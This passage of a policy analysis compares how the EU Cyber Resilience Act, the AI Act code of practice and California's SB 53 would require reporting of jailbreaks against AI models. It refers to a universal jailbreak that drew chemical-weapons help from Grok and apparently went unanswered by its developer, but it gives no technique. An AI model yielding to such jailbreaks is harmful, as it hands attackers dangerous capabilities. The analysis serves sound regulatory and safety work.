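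SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). Anthropic's severity scale uses a similar baseline, but under SB 53 a developer can't excuse its model's answer by pointing out that a competitor's model would have given it too.

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but nothing in the second case meets the definition. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips.

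### What the label changes

| Law | The jailbreak used in the attack | The jailbreak nobody used |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably reportable if the model is part of a covered product. The developer warns a national emergency team and ENISA within 24 hours. | Anyone may report it voluntarily |
| AI Act and code of practice | Probably reportable for companies that signed the code. The developer tells the AI Office within five days. | Not reportable, but relevant to the developer's risk assessment |
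| US clearinghouse | Voluntary, if the clearinghouse accepts jailbreaks | The same |
| SB 53 | Not reportable, because the damage is too small | Not reportable |

If a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, the EU's reporting duty starts when someone exploits it, even if the harm is small, whereas if it counts only as an AI incident, the duty depends on how much harm follows. Authorities would therefore learn about a jailbreak sooner if it counted as a vulnerability, perhaps in time to protect other people, and they would learn more about the technique. A notification under the Cyber Resilience Act describes the weakness, the exploit and any remedies. A California report's fields, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Another developer could do little with this information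 to protect its own model.

The earlier trigger could also produce far too many reports. People with bad intentions probably jailbreak popular chatbots every day, and the Cyber Resilience Act, read strictly, might require a warning about each new technique within 24 hours. The Commission could prevent this by explaining which jailbreaks it considers vulnerabilities, perhaps only those that give an attacker meaningful help.

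From December 2027, classifying jailbreaks as vulnerabilities will affect more than reporting, because the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers, based on a risk assessment, to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Since nobody knows how to build a capable chat model with no jailbreaks, a very strict reading could keep all capable chat models out of covered products. The Commission's guidance is more flexible. According to Orrick, the Commission accepts that manufacturers can't eliminate all risk, but they may have to change a product's design, functions or purpose if the available measures don't adequately address a risk. For example, a developer that knew of an unfixed universal jailbreak might have to remove an agent's access to some tools before releasing the agent.

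Neither label creates a duty to report the second case. If Barton-Cooper found the chemical weapons jailbreak of Grok today, xAI could still leave the email unanswered without breaching any of these reporting rules. Lawmakers could change this by requiring the largest developers to report universal jailbreaks for weapons or serious cyberattacks before anyone uses them. The main objection is that governments would hold details of attacks that developers had not yet blocked. The European Union already faces that problem with ordinary vulnerabilities, and requires its reporting platform to share information about unfixed ones only with people who need it. A first report about a jailbreak could reveal even less by leaving out the prompt and giving only the affected model, the type of danger and the expected date of a fix.
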